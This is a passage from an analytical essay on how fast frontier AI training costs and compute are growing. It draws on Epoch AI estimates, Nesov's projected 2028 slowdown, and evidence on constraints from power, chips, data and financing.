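Each rate depends on just two models, and moving the start by five months, from OpenAI Five to GPT-3, changes it from 2.4 to 2.9. Still, costs seem to have grown faster than 2.4-fold a year among recent language models. If they had grown 2.4-fold a year since GPT-4, Grok 4 would have cost about $300 million. Cottier's 2023 guess of $380 million for the largest run of 2025 was fairly close, even though Cottier expected a much lower growth rate from then on.

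If costs grew 2.4-fold a year from Grok 4's, the largest training run would pass $1 billion in about April 2026. If they grew 3.5-fold a year, it would do so in about January 2026. Both dates are earlier than the 2024 study projected, but Epoch AI's table has no costs for later models that could confirm either one. At the lower rate, the cost would reach 1% of US GDP in 2032 and equal all of GDP at the end of 2037. At the higher rate, it would reach 1% in 2030 and all of GDP in early 2034. Heim's mid-2030s date falls between the 2034 and 2037 dates.

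## What would slow the growth, and has it slowed?

If developers reached a limit on spending, training compute would grow only about as fast as hardware improves. Leading developers had not reached such a limit by autumn 2026, when their spending on computing was still growing three- to fourfold a year. But the world's supply of AI chips grows more slowly than their spending, and the cloud companies that buy most of the chips were on course to spend more than their businesses brought in.

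### Growth after spending stops rising

If spending on each new model stays flat and compute per dollar grows 1.4-fold a year, a thousandfold increase in compute takes about 21 years, compared with five years at fourfold annual growth. If spending instead rises 3% a year with the economy, the increase takes 19 years.

A flat yearly budget for chips has a gentler effect at first. Chips last for several years, so a company that buys the same amount each year keeps adding to its stock until it retires as many chips as it buys. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives this as its reason for not expecting AI progress to stop abruptly even if the growth of compute slows.

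Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI, but they can add only a little more. Runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a rival that starts later with better chips and algorithms can overtake them. Stretching a run from three and a half months to nine gives a one-time 2.6-fold increase in compute, equal to about eight months of growth at the fourfold pace or nearly three years at the 1.4-fold pace.

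### Why the limit could arrive by 2029

In the forum post *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov argued that money would run short long before training costs approached GDP. Nesov priced whole training systems, including buildings and power equipment, and extended the trend. The last column compares each price with US GDP, about $30.5 trillion.

| Year | Training system | Cost | Share of US GDP |
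|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips | $4–5 billion | 0.015% |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips | $22–28 billion | 0.08% |
| 2028 | If the trend holds | $140 billion | 0.5% |
| 2030 | If the trend holds | $770 billion | 2.5% |

Nesov called the 2028 system "borderline plausible" and thought the 2030 one probably couldn't be built unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. Nesov's limit comes early because it counts the full purchase price. By the depreciation formula in the previous section, a run of three and a half months on the $140 billion system would use up only about $13 billion of its value, but someone would still have to raise the $140 billion to buy it.

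The computing power of the largest systems has grown 3.55-fold a year since GPT-4, a rate that amounts to about 2,000-fold over the six years to 2028. If funding then stayed flat and computing power per dollar grew 1.4-fold a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

Several commenters thought this was too pessimistic. One expected competition to erode Nvidia's profit margins, making data centers 30–60% cheaper. Nesov replied that a 60% saving would remove less than three of the 22 years, and that if it came quickly, it would speed up growth before 2030 and make the later slowdown look sharper. Another commenter calculated from chip supply that if output grew 1.3-fold and chips became 1.2 times as efficient each year, compute would grow 1.56-fold a year, and the second 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years. Nesov also moved the date to around 2045 after allowing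 for AI companies growing richer.

Other replies argued instead that slower growth in spending could also slow progress in chips and algorithms. Chipmakers pay for research out of sales, so flat spending on chips could slow the improvement in price-performance. Better algorithms depend partly on experiments that need compute. One commenter guessed that if compute and hiring stopped growing, algorithmic progress would halve within two or three years. If so, a slowdown in compute by 2029 might not become obvious in AI progress until 2031 or 2032.

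Nesov's projected trend has held so far. The 2026 system in the projection has roughly the computing power of 1.1 million H100 chips, and the largest known data center in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the equivalent of an estimated 1.5 million. The 2028 system would need the equivalent of about 15 million. Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million by January 2028, according to Epoch AI, which implies that the largest site will grow only about 2.2-fold a year. Plans for single data centers are therefore falling behind Nesov's trend, though a bigger run is still possible because developers can train across several sites.

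### Could something else run out first?

In 2024 Epoch AI studied whether fourfold annual growth could technically continue until 2030, leaving aside whether anyone would pay for it. It concluded that runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, almost 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible. It also estimated separately the largest run that each of four constraints would allow.

| Constraint | What Epoch AI expected by 2030 | Largest run it would allow (FLOP) |
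|---|---|---|
| Power | 2–45 gigawatts for one developer, spread over many US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | the equivalent of 20–400 million H100s for one run | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | unavoidable delays as chips exchange results | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Power was the tightest constraint, followed by chips. To estimate the power needed, Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose training required 27 megawatts of capacity. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI assumed that chips would become four times as energy-efficient, that less precise arithmetic would double the efficiency again, and that runs would last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed 24-fold, to about 6 gigawatts.

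The assumption that training runs will get longer now looks doubtful. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, cites reports that frontier runs have settled at around two months. Without the threefold lengthening, the run in the 2024 study would need about 17 gigawatts. *AI in 2030* projects that the largest runs of 2030 will need about 10 gigawatts and use around 10^29 FLOP, slightly less compute than the run in the 2024 study. It still projects continued growth until 2030, with investment as the biggest uncertainty.

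Estimates differ most on the data constraint. Epoch AI assumed that a model needs about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Nesov pointed out that many newer models use only a small fraction of their parameters at a time, a design that may need 240 tokens for each parameter in use. At that ratio, a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP would need 1,400 trillion tokens, far more than the supply of natural text. *AI in 2030* also states that developers could exhaust public text before 2027, but forecasts that images, video and AI-generated text will fill the gap.

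Epoch AI has since identified the leading developers' share of the world's chips as another limit. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute quadrupled that year, while the world's tripled. If two companies started with 20% and kept quadrupling their compute each year while the world's tripled, they would reach about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as total supply.

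Growth in that supply has already slowed. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The lower rate matches what we would expect from spending and chip prices. The big cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and a dollar has bought 1.49 times as much chip performance each year (1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5). Epoch AI calculates that for total compute to keep up with fourfold growth, AI capital spending would have to more than double every year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even doubling would take it to $8 trillion in 2030, or about 8% of today's world output.

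### Could AI pay for its own growth?

Spending on that scale could make sense if AI does much of the world's work. Workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, and according to the 2024 study, capturing even a fraction of that would justify investing trillions.

*GATE* turns this idea into a model with a feedback loop. Investment in chips and research produces "effective compute", computing power adjusted for better algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI can perform a larger share of the tasks in the economy, and each on a larger scale. Automation raises output, and part of the extra output goes back into AI. A hypothetical planner chooses how much to invest at each point to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. If a large enough training run could automate all work, the best plan in such a model is to quickly devote more than 10% of world GDP to AI, as *AI in 2030*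 notes.

The model also includes factors that slow investment, such as the rising cost of compute described earlier. Users can add uncertainty about how much compute full automation requires, which should lower investment. They can also assume that investors ignore benefits to others, as private companies tend to.

The result is a reason to doubt that spending must stop at 1% of GDP, but it is much weaker evidence that spending will go higher. The planner in the basic version knows in advance that automation will arrive, while real investors have to guess, and *GATE* leaves out data shortages. The 10% also covers the economy's total investment in AI, most of which would not go to one training run.

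One of the factors that would slow growth in the model may already be visible. Buyers of AI chips have been getting more performance for their money, but the hourly price of renting a graphics processor rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Epoch AI attributes this to tight supply as OpenAI and Anthropic rushed to secure more compute.

### Has spending slowed?

Headlines about AI investment usually concern total spending, which is more than a thousand times the cost of one training run.

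| | Amount | Share of US GDP | Recent growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies, 2026 | nearly $700 billion | 2.3% | 1.7-fold |
| OpenAI's spending on computing, 2026 | about $50 billion | 0.16% | 3-fold |
| Final training run of Grok 4, 2025 | $500 million | 0.002% | 3.5-fold (trend for frontier models) |

The first figure is a forecast from Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). It covers maintenance and future capacity as well as chips. The second is the amount OpenAI has committed to spend, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and it covers serving customers as well as research. OpenAI divided its compute about equally between the two in 2025, and Denain and Wu estimated that final runs took a tenth of research compute in 2024. If both proportions hold in 2026, OpenAI will spend about $2.5 billion on the final runs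 of all its models, or less than 0.01% of GDP.

Developers' total spending on computing has grown about as fast as Heim's argument requires. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI estimates that this spending has grown fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

Revenue has risen with it. By May 2026 Anthropic's annualized revenue exceeded $47 billion, about five times what it had been five months earlier, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). In 2024 Epoch AI had suggested that a new model earning more than $20 billion in its first year might persuade investors to pay for much larger training runs. Both companies' total annualized revenue now exceeds that figure, though neither publishes revenue by model. This growth is the best evidence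 that the limit on spending can rise, although sales would have to keep multiplying to support Nesov's $770 billion system.

Developers can also borrow against future sales. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion, which Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. About $35 billion of the debt pays for Google's TPU chips, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the debt with that guarantee, but wanted 8.5% on the part without it, which would also be repaid last. Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

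Epoch AI reported in June that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep expanding.

Some investors have become wary of heavy spending. In April Axios, citing Bloomberg, linked weaker demand for OpenAI's shares to its heavy spending on compute. If lenders lost confidence too, construction would slow only after a delay, because they have already committed money for 2027. They expect to pay out about $24 billion of the debt for Anthropic's TPU chips by that summer.

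### Has training compute slowed?

The record for single training runs is harder to interpret. GPT-4's run used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and Grok 4's, 28 months later, used about 5 × 10^26, so compute grew 3.9-fold a year. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run. If the compute used in the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year after July 2025, the largest run by September 2026 would have used more than six times as much as Grok 4's.

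One model, GPT-5, clearly broke the trend. OpenAI used less compute to train it than it had used for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. The AI publication Transformer describes two explanations, both temporary: developers were waiting for larger data centers, and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance than making the initial training run bigger. Epoch AI expected a return to the trend with GPT-6, "though perhaps not for long".

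OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but Epoch AI's summary includes no public estimate of its training compute. Data on the leading companies' models have been scarce since early 2025, so there may well have been a larger training run that outsiders couldn't measure. The evidence on total compute is clearer. OpenAI had about 17 times as much at the end of 2025 as two years earlier, so it could have trained much larger models but at first chose to use the capacity in other ways.

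### Cheaper AI and a more expensive frontier

Although training costs have risen, the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. Estimates also vary with the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work that found a yearly fall of about 24-fold on one mathematics test, MATH 500, and only about threefold on another, AIME 2024.

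These figures measure the cost of running a finished model that reaches a fixed standard. Heim extrapolates the cost of training the best model available, a standard that rises every year. A developer that learns to get the same results from a tenth of the compute can release a cheaper model or spend as much as before on a better one, and leading developers have done both.

Lower prices have not reduced total spending either, because people use AI more as it gets cheaper. Two Epoch AI researchers estimated that the number of tokens the world can generate is growing three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The revenue from this growing use helps developers pay for larger training runs. But it also means they give up more revenue when they train, because chips used for training can't serve paying customers.
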